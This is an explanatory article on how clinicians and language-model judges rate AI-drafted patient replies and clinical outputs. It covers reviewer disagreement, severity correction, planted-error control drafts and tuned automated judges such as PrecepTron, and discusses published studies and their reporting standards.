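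The benchmark is also small, and some of the disagreement may come from the different roles of physicians and nurses. The model's score covers all 100 partly synthetic messages and compares its drafts only with the physician's replies, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.26 is too small to be meaningful. But the main finding doesn't depend on it. Even if clinicians matched each other twice as well as these three did, they would still rewrite about half of a colleague's text.

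### Where the clinicians agreed

The clinicians agreed more about what kinds of content to include. The researchers sorted sentences into eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and logistics, and scored whether two replies covered the same ones. The score between clinicians was 0.62, compared with 0.64 for the best model. It was 0.80 for empathy and questions about symptoms, but only 0.07 for treatment plans and 0.06 for backup plans, which tell the patient what to do if things get worse.

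These two low scores have different explanations. All three clinicians left out a treatment plan in 93% of the messages, so they nearly always agreed. But the score ignores cases in which both replies omit a theme and depends entirely on the few messages in which someone proposed treatment. Kappa can be low for a similar reason when errors are rare.

Clinicians disagreed about whether to include backup plans. At least one clinician included one in 53% of the messages, but no message had one from all three. Some clinicians told the researchers that backup plans burden patients more than they help. A draft that includes one will therefore annoy some reviewers, while a draft without one will look incomplete to others, and changing the model won't produce a single text that satisfies both groups.

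### Faults that the models share

The Dartmouth study also found differences between the models and clinicians in general. The table shows how often each theme appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts from three small models whose only instruction was to answer as the patient's doctor. The figures are averages over the three sets of messages.

| Theme | Clinicians' replies | Unadapted models' drafts |
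|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The frequent assessments and plans in the models' drafts are a strong candidate for a systematic model error. In each of the three sets of messages, clinicians gave a treatment plan in at most 27% of replies. The models averaged 82% across the sets, so they must have given one in at least 46% of drafts in every set. The difference is therefore too large to come from one clinician's preferences or one unusual set of messages.

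The evidence about questions is less clear, because the clinicians' average of 36% combines sets with very different rates. The physician asked about symptoms in 79% of replies to the partly synthetic messages, and the nurses did so in 23% of theirs. Both wrote under ideal conditions, with a separate box to fill in for each theme and an instruction to imagine unlimited time. Only 5% of the replies clinicians had actually sent to patients contained such a question, close to the models' 2%.

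Omitting questions can still do harm. Clinicians who know the patient, or who plan to call, may not need to ask in writing, whereas a model has only the message and a summary of the record. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft said the medication might require changes to her diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

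Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed AI replies to messages sent to primary care physicians. For general messages, it recorded limitations in gathering information 52 times out of 139 and in delivering information 56 times. The main problems included not asking appropriate follow-up questions and not matching the information to the patient's needs.

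Training and instructions both changed how often drafts asked about symptoms, as we would expect if the cause of the missing questions lies in the model. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained the small models on 144,000 past exchanges, the models gave far fewer assessments and plans but still asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, probably because the replies they learned from seldom asked either. The researchers then trained the models to prefer replies that covered the themes over versions with a theme removed, and the share of drafts that asked about symptoms rose to 29%.

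Describing the themes in the prompt raised it to 26%, but assessments and plans remained about as common as before. A hospital could therefore test whether a suspected fault is systematic by changing the prompt and counting again, without asking clinicians for new ratings.

### Overly nice or pleasantly kind

Clinicians' comments on drafts help explain why they edit them, particularly for style. Tai-Seale and colleagues asked the physicians in San Diego how likely they were to recommend the drafts to colleagues, from 0 to 10, and why. Some disliked the "overly nice" tone, while one valued the empathy and said it "makes me feel better sending it". They had used the same tool, so they may well have been judging the same quality differently.

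Physicians who noticed a machine-like style did not always give low scores. One who gave a 9 or 10 said the replies still sounded very robotic but were extremely helpful as a starting point. Another, who gave 6 or less, found them too nice and wordy but said they sometimes offered good advice. Both saw faults in the style and some value in the content, so they seem to have differed mainly in their tolerance for machine-written text.

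Comments from Stanford were also divided. Tone was the most common subject, with 14 negative comments, 10 positive and 2 neutral. Clinicians agreed more about length, with 8 of 11 comments negative and only 1 positive. Garcia and colleagues note that some clinicians preferred longer, more empathetic replies and others shorter, more formal ones. Most of these clinicians would probably be happier with shorter drafts, but no single tone would satisfy most of them.

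The comments cannot show how common each view is. Only 73 of the 162 Stanford clinicians completed both surveys, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to write comments. The researchers also did not link each comment to a particular draft, so two physicians who disagree about tone may have received different kinds of messages and therefore different drafts. Studies in which clinicians rate the same replies without knowing their source avoid that problem, but they don't measure how clinicians feel about sending the words under their own name.

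### Trust, responsibility and workload

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Writes Back*, interviewed 21 physicians at the University of California, Irvine, who had used a drafting tool for at least three months. Most had no ethical objection to using the drafts as long as a physician reviewed each reply and controlled what went out. One compared this with signing off on a reply written by a nurse or a trainee. Several opposed fully automated replies because of the risk to patients.

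Some of the physicians thought it was enough to give patients a disclaimer, and others wanted patients to consent. One psychiatrist avoided AI drafts or removed the disclaimer for patients who were paranoid about technology. A reviewer may therefore reject a sound draft because of who will receive it, and a usage log would record this the same way as a rejection for poor quality.

The physicians generally held the sender responsible for a bad reply. One worried that overworked medical assistants would "just point and click" without looking into anything. The concern is reasonable, but in tests physicians also let most planted errors through. People can't report errors they didn't notice, so interviews are likely to underestimate how often people miss errors, even when everyone answers honestly. The volunteers in this study may also have been more interested in the tool, or more careful with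 it, than their colleagues.

One San Diego physician who gave the drafts a recommendation score of 9 or 10 still feared missing inaccuracies because of a busy workload. A low scorer had used the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because replies to patients they didn't know well needed less personalization. But a clinician who doesn't know the patient is also less likely to notice a wrong detail without opening the record. The low scorer may therefore have run a greater risk when using the drafts, even though the recommendation scores would suggest that the high scorer relied on them more.

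Clinicians' reports about their workload often conflict with the logs. At Stanford, the task load score fell from 61 out of 100 before the pilot to 47 afterwards, and 12 of the 13 comments about time were positive, but the recorded time per reply did not change significantly. The physicians in *Poetic or Prosaic?* also reported saving time while using the drafts less and less. Guo and colleagues found the same contrast across the live pilots in their review.

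Both sources could be right, since editing a draft may take less mental effort than writing a reply, even if it takes as long. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the relief may also come from the novelty of the tool or from taking part in a study. They had no comparison group without drafts, so they could not separate these effects. Lower effort is also not necessarily good for patients, because the work would also feel easier to a clinician who stopped checking the record.

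### Drafts adapted to one clinician

If clinicians want different replies, the obvious remedy is to tailor drafts to each of them. One physician in San Diego looked forward to drafts that could "mimic each physician's language/tone". Seegmiller and colleagues also call for models adapted to individual clinicians, but they did not test any. Their models learned from many clinicians' pooled replies and from themes the researchers had defined, although Dartmouth's news article describes the method as adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate.

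The clinician benchmark suggests that personalization could help. A model that perfectly imitated one of the three clinicians would still score only about 0.24, on average, when drafting for the other two. Drafts tailored to each clinician could score higher, but how much higher depends on how consistent that clinician is. If a clinician answered the same message again a month later, the second reply would differ from the first through occasion variation alone. If those two replies scored 0.40 against each other, even a perfect imitation could not be expected to score much higher. Seegmiller and colleagues did not collect repeated replies.

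None of the pilots described here compared personalized drafts with generic ones, so they can't show whether clinicians accept personalized drafts more often. A hospital could find out by randomly giving clinicians one kind or the other for each message. The two kinds should differ only in style, not in medical content, because a model that learns from a clinician's past replies may also copy what that clinician tends to leave out, such as any mention of blood tests.

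Clinicians might accept more drafts because the drafts needed fewer changes, or because a familiar voice made them seem more trustworthy and discouraged checking, so higher acceptance alone would not show that the drafts had improved. A familiar voice could also lead to more checking, because a clinician who no longer has to fix the tone could spend that time on the facts. Dr Costa, for example, might have opened the patient's record if he had not been busy rewriting the cough reply.

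Researchers could settle the question by planting the same errors in generic and personalized drafts. Suppose clinicians correct a third of the errors in generic drafts and a quarter of those in personalized ones. A study would need roughly 460 faulty drafts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each clinician reviewed four faulty drafts, the study would need about 230 clinicians, compared with the 20 physicians in the experiment on patient messages. It would need more clinicians if some catch far more errors than others.

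## Changing the panel: training, adjudication and automated judges

Besides personalizing drafts for each clinician, hospitals and researchers can change how the drafts are reviewed. They can train the reviewers, have them discuss their scores, add more reviewers, adjust the scores afterwards, or use a language model as the judge. Few studies have measured how much these changes help.

### Practice cases and written definitions

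Training mainly gets reviewers to read the questions the same way. Pakull and colleagues gave the seven Essen oncologists an online session, two reference documents and five practice letters. An on-screen decision tree then led them to a category for each error. All of this concerned how to classify errors and use the software. The published description includes no guidance on how good a letter should be before the oncologists recommended it, which may be why their recommendation scores still varied so much.

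A study in Ghent had more reviewers and similar preparation. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 clinicians all checked the same 30 summaries of hospital discharge letters, with a manual, a live demonstration and a question session to prepare them. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was still only 0.36, and the lowest was 0.07. Many also marked errors in the wrong way, so the researchers could not analyze their explanations.

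The Ghent clinicians disagreed most about medication, partly because an instruction to "show temporary medication" was ambiguous. In one letter, vitamin D appeared on the admission list but not on the discharge list, and the model called it "unchanged". Some reviewers counted that as an invention. A clearer definition could reduce case-specific differences by settling how to label such cases, but reviewers could not use it to decide whether the patient should keep taking vitamin D.

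Reviewers may also understand a definition but prefer their own judgment. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labeled 50 cases from a test of language models for molecular tumor boards. One chose the intended label every time. The other did so in 34 cases, including 19 of the 20 "unsupported" ones but only one of the ten with "insufficient information". The researchers suggest that the second oncologist may have followed preferred clinical practice instead of the strict definitions. Training on that one label might get the two to agree. The second oncologist would presumably still hold the same clinical opinion, but the data would no longer show it.

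None of these studies had an untrained comparison group, so they can't show how much the training helped. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects among professional scorers at big testing companies. Those companies train their scorers heavily, but many of the scorers also have years of experience, which may explain part of the result.

Training can give reviewers a shared bias. If the person who writes the model answers for the practice cases never looks for a missing blood test, every reviewer who learns from those answers may stop looking too. Reviewers would then agree more often but miss more errors. A fair test would train a random half of the reviewers, then compare the two groups on how often their members agree and how many known errors they catch.

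### Discussion, tie-breaks and removed reviewers

Discussion helps when one reviewer has noticed something that the others missed. If the four clinicians discussed the cough reply, Dr Brandt could point out the missing blood test, and Dr Ahmed might well lower the score of 5. But if the other three talked Dr Duval out of switching the drug, the panel would also agree, and a real difference of clinical opinion would disappear from the record. Researchers should keep the scores from before the discussion, because the agreed score doesn't show which of these happened.

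An adjudicator can sometimes check reviewers' judgments against the evidence. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), a lead clinician compared statements that reviewers had marked as wrong with the recording of the consultation. One human-written note wrongly said that the patient's wife and children were unwell with vomiting, when the patient had mentioned only one child with some vomiting. Other marked statements were conditions that the consulting clinician had inferred but the patient had never stated, so whether they were errors depended on what the reviewer thought a note should contain. This kind of check separates errors in the text from differences between reviewers, but it misses any error that no reviewer marked.

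Many studies settle disagreements by vote. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge whether five language models had correctly filled the gap in exam-style questions. The physicians worked alone and never discussed their standards. All ten judged the same 200 questions, and two of them judged each of the other 3,600. If those two left any answer without a majority, the tenth physician also voted, which settled 2,537 of the 2,770 open answers (91.6%).

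That rate is weak evidence that the labels are right. When two people split on a yes-or-no question, a third vote always produces a majority. One physician therefore decided about one in seven of the 18,000 labels in this part of the study. If that physician was lenient, those labels are biased toward "correct".

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) had six medical experts each judge 200 answers that models had given to exam questions, including 15 answers that all six received. They excluded one expert's work because that person's judgments on the 15 shared answers stood out from the others'. The remaining five had a kappa of 0.92 on those answers, but removing the person who disagrees most will nearly always raise agreement.

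A later analysis suggests that the dropped reviewer was not simply careless. A senior physician examined 71 answers on which a human reviewer had disagreed with the unanimous verdict of seven language models. In 20 of them, the answer fitted the question as worded but differed from the official one, usually because the researchers had removed the multiple-choice options that made the intended meaning clear. The dropped reviewer had judged 13 of these 20 and accepted 12, which is defensible. The remaining reviewers accepted all seven of theirs.

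Researchers can also analyze disagreement without reducing it to a single verdict. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups people who label texts for racism by perspective and gives each text a separate score for each group. The same method might identify a group of clinicians who, unlike others, want a backup plan in every reply, but it would need many ratings from each clinician.

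### More reviewers, repeat ratings and severity correction

Suppose a single rating varies around a draft's quality with a variance of 1.0, of which 0.3 comes from severity, 0.4 from case-specific differences and 0.3 from occasion variation. Suppose also that all reviewers overrate long replies by half a point. The table shows how much of this variance and bias remains after different changes to the panel.

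| Who rates a long draft | Severity | Case-specific | Occasion | Total variance | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, once | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 | +0.5 points |
| The same reviewer, twice | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.85 | +0.5 points |
| One reviewer, with a perfect severity correction | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.5 points |
| Two reviewers, once each | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | +0.5 points |
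| Ten reviewers, once each | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | +0.5 points |

A second reviewer improves the score's reliability much more than a second rating from the same reviewer does. Repeat ratings are still useful for measuring how much a reviewer's ratings vary from one occasion to another, and a study could collect them by returning one draft in ten to the same reviewer after a few weeks.

Adding reviewers makes the panel's average more reliable, but it doesn't make any individual more reliable, and published coefficients often blur this difference. The Ghent researchers report a median kappa of 0.36 and an intraclass correlation of 0.945 for the same answers. They explain the gap partly by the many layout questions to which nearly everyone answered yes. A simpler explanation is that the 0.945 describes the average of all 31 clinicians. The usual formula for the reliability of an average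 is:

reliability of a panel of k = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer. If r is 0.36 and k is 31, the result is 0.946, almost exactly the published figure. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) states explicitly that its coefficients describe the average of five experts. Solving for r gives the reliability of one reviewer in each study.

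| Judgment | Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Implied reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent, content of the summary | 31 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Ghent, overall quality | 31 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Chinese medicine, Western diagnosis | 5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Chinese medicine, how to take the remedy | 5 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

On these figures, one clinician's overall rating of a Ghent summary is a very weak predictor of how another would rate it. A panel would need about 36 such clinicians to reach a reliability of 0.8. This may be partly because the summaries were similar in quality, since one model wrote them all from one prompt.

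Correcting for severity takes fewer resources than adding reviewers. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), five oncologists scored 237 treatment plans, written by two models and by oncologists, without knowing the source of each plan. The analysis estimated one adjustment for each reviewer and one for each case. The reviewer adjustment corrects for general strictness, but it can't correct for a reviewer who is strict only with plans that sound machine-written.

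Correcting for severity also doesn't help with reviewers who avoid the ends of the scale. Someone who gives poor drafts a 3 and excellent ones a 4 may have the same average as a colleague who gives them a 2 and a 5, so there is no difference in severity to correct. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a model that estimates each rater's use of the scale separately. They recommend three to five raters per text, with enough overlap to link all the raters.

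### Control drafts with known errors

A hospital can mix drafts with planted errors into its reviewers' ordinary work, as long as the software stops these drafts from reaching patients. These drafts measure how closely reviewers check and can reveal an error that the whole panel misses. The mix should also include sound drafts, to show how often a reviewer raises a false alarm.

The planted errors have to be serious enough to affect the patient's care. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), raters judged whether planted errors of 13 types in 117 medical answers would change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said yes in 80% of ratings, including every rating of a wrong dose.

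The control drafts should include omissions as well as wrong facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automated error checker on drafts that clinicians had either used or ignored. The drafts they used were less likely to leave the patient's question partly unanswered (by 8.0 percentage points) or to greet the patient by the wrong name (2.3 points), but more likely to miss a need for more urgent care (1.1 points). Clinicians may be better at screening out obvious faults than subtle ones, but the evidence is thin, because 1.1 points is only one or two of the 132 drafts they used.

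Judging one reviewer takes a fair number of control drafts. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors in the long run will catch between 8 and 13 out of 15 about nine times in ten. A hospital that retrained everyone who caught fewer than 10 would therefore often retrain people who were just unlucky.

### Model judges have severity too

A language model can score thousands of drafts without fatigue affecting the scores, so many researchers now use one in place of a panel. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues tested this practice in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (September 2026). Their dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to the work of 160 clinicians and nine AI models in seven earlier studies. The scored work consists of diagnoses, management decisions and consultation notes, not replies to patients.

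Three commercial models then scored the same responses with the same published criteria. The table gives the average score, as a percentage of full marks, on two of the tasks.

| Task | Physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 88% | 71% | 80% | 77% |
| Diagnostic cases with a 19-point marking scheme | 74% | 57% | 59% | 74% |

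Claude appears to score severely on both tasks, but on emergency department cases it gave an average of 82%, compared with 78% from the physicians. The journal and emergency cases used the same scale. If researchers had measured Claude's severity on the journal cases and added 17 points to all its scores, its emergency average would have risen to 99%.

Some of this change could come from the physicians, whose standards may have differed between the two sets. But Claude also went from the strictest of the three models to the most lenient, which the physicians' standards can't explain. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates one severity value for each model that rates summaries, but a single value would not describe Claude well here. Newer models have since replaced all three judges, and their severity would also need checking on each task.

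Using several model judges is not necessarily safer than using one. Oren and colleagues had two clinical experts and three language models score 330 of their invented patient descriptions. The models agreed almost perfectly with one another. On descriptions written from basic facts alone, agreement about the patient's sense of threat was only 0.10 across all five raters, although the three models still agreed closely. The models' scores alone would have made the ratings look highly reliable.

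### A judge tuned to one panel

Buckley and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a smaller open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. The trained model, PrecepTron, can run on a hospital's own computers. Its agreement with physicians on the journal cases rose from 82% before training to 92%, the same as between physicians. On the 19-point cases, it rose from 46% to 61%, compared with 67% between physicians. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead of training the model did not consistently help.

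These percentages come from lenient comparisons. On the journal cases, scores count as agreeing if they are within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, so a judge could consistently score one point higher than the physicians and still agree with them every time. The researchers also compared PrecepTron with the panel's final or average score but compared the physicians with one another. This favors PrecepTron, because an average is easier to match than one person's score. Philipp and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing each physician against the other nine. The average physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the consensus, and the best model judge had 0.694.

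PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. Buckley and colleagues regard this as a way to make results reproducible, since each new panel of physicians has its own grading habits. With a tuned judge, researchers would grade a model released next year by the same standard as one tested last year. Training PrecepTron three times from different random starting points changed its agreement with physicians by only a couple of points.

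However, PrecepTron had learned from the graders of those studies, using different cases. The match therefore shows that it learned their standard, but does not show whether other physicians would have reached the same findings. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits its panel's preferences and biases.

In one of the researchers' own examples, GPT-5 was given only the first few words of a case, about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. Its three suggestions were an overactive thyroid with atrial fibrillation, atrial fibrillation alone, and atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder. The correct diagnosis was an abnormal opening between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier procedure for atrial fibrillation. PrecepTron still gave the answer a 5, the score for a list that includes the correct diagnosis. The researchers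 call this a borderline judgment that may reflect the leniency of the physician whose grading PrecepTron had learned.

A tuned judge is therefore useful for comparing models under a fixed standard, but much less useful for deciding whether any of them is safe. Even the comparison could fail if a new model makes a kind of mistake that did not appear in the responses the physicians scored.

### Swapping in another panel

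Buckley and colleagues suggest that researchers could "swap out" one panel's preferences for another's. For example, researchers could tune one judge to generalists' preferences and another to specialists', then have both score the same responses. Buckley's team has not tried this yet. If one model beat another under both judges, the result would not depend on which of the two panels set the standard.

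Both panels should score the same training responses, because otherwise any difference between the automated judges might come only from the cases they learned from. Small differences between the judges would also mean little, because PrecepTron still disagreed with its own panel on 39% of the responses to the 19-point cases.

Swapping panels can't show which one is right, either. Kidney specialists might mark down the cough reply for the missing blood test while a general panel let it pass. Automated judges tuned to the two panels could then disagree about thousands of similar replies, and someone would still have to check the records and the guidelines. A company might also pick the panel that favors its product, so researchers should name the panel before they see the results.

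### How model judges differ from physicians

Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers more favorably than models from other families rated the same answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points. They interpret this as bias toward a model's own work, but a judge that is lenient toward all answers would show the same pattern. To separate the two, researchers would have to subtract the judge's leniency toward answers from unrelated models. Buckley and colleagues had each of their three commercial models score the answers of all three and found no systematic self-preference.

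Model judges also rarely abstain. The German physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two model judges that agreed best with the physicians never abstained, so a hospital can't rely on such a judge to refer difficult drafts to a person. More abstentions would help only if the model abstained on the answers it was likely to misjudge, and the study did not test whether it would.

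In the Polish study, a model judge accepted 270 of 743 answers, while the human experts accepted 220. The senior physician's review of 71 disputed answers shows where the models and the experts tend to disagree. The table gives the human reviewer's verdicts, and the models' verdicts were always the opposite because the researchers had selected answers on which the models unanimously contradicted the reviewer.

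| Feature of the answer | Answers | Accepted by the human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Error in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 0 |
| Valid answer to another reading of the question | 20 | 19 |
| Less specific than the official answer | 12 | 8 |
| Medical term that does not exist | 14 | 2 |
| Real medical term used wrongly | 4 | 1 |
| Real medical term spelled or written wrongly | 10 | 1 |

The models tended to accept an answer that contained the expected information, even if it also contained something false. This is a serious weakness when judging wordy drafts. The cough reply, for example, gives reasonable advice but misstates how long the patient has taken her tablets, and a model that mainly looks for the advice could give it full marks. In this sample, the models also accepted invented and misspelled terms that physicians rejected. Because of how the cases were selected, the table can't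 show how common such disagreements are.

Outside medicine, *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) also found that nine language models differed systematically from people in severity and in their use of the scale when rating hate speech.

### What to report about reviewers

Existing guidance covers these studies unevenly. Pakull and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for studies of language models in health care, and the Ghent researchers planned their evaluation with a framework called QUEST. Philipp and colleagues state that no established checklist directly fitted their design. Whichever guideline applies, readers can't separate the reviewers from the model unless a report states:

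- the reviewers' specialties, experience and familiarity with AI tools, and whether they helped to run the study
- what they knew about the source of the text, and whether they could open the patient's record
- what training they had, and who wrote the answers to the practice cases
- how many drafts each person rated, and how many of those a colleague also rated
- each reviewer's average score, spread of scores and number of errors marked, under an anonymous code
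- how the researchers settled disagreements, with the original scores
- whether they removed anyone, with the results before and after
- whether a reliability coefficient describes one reviewer or the panel's average
- results on control drafts and repeat ratings, if there were any

Studies are more informative when they report figures for each rater. Those published by Pakull and colleagues show that two of the seven oncologists gave more than half of the unfavorable scores. Philipp and colleagues report only panel-level summaries of their physicians' results, but plan to release the underlying annotations. The Ghent researchers identified one clinician who agreed unusually little with the others, but kept that person's ratings and showed that leaving them out hardly changed the overall reliability.

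For a model judge, Buckley and colleagues recommend reporting the model and its version, the prompts, the calibration data, and the model's agreement with physicians alongside the physicians' agreement with one another. A report on a judge tuned on physicians' scores should also describe those physicians in as much detail as if they had rated every draft themselves.
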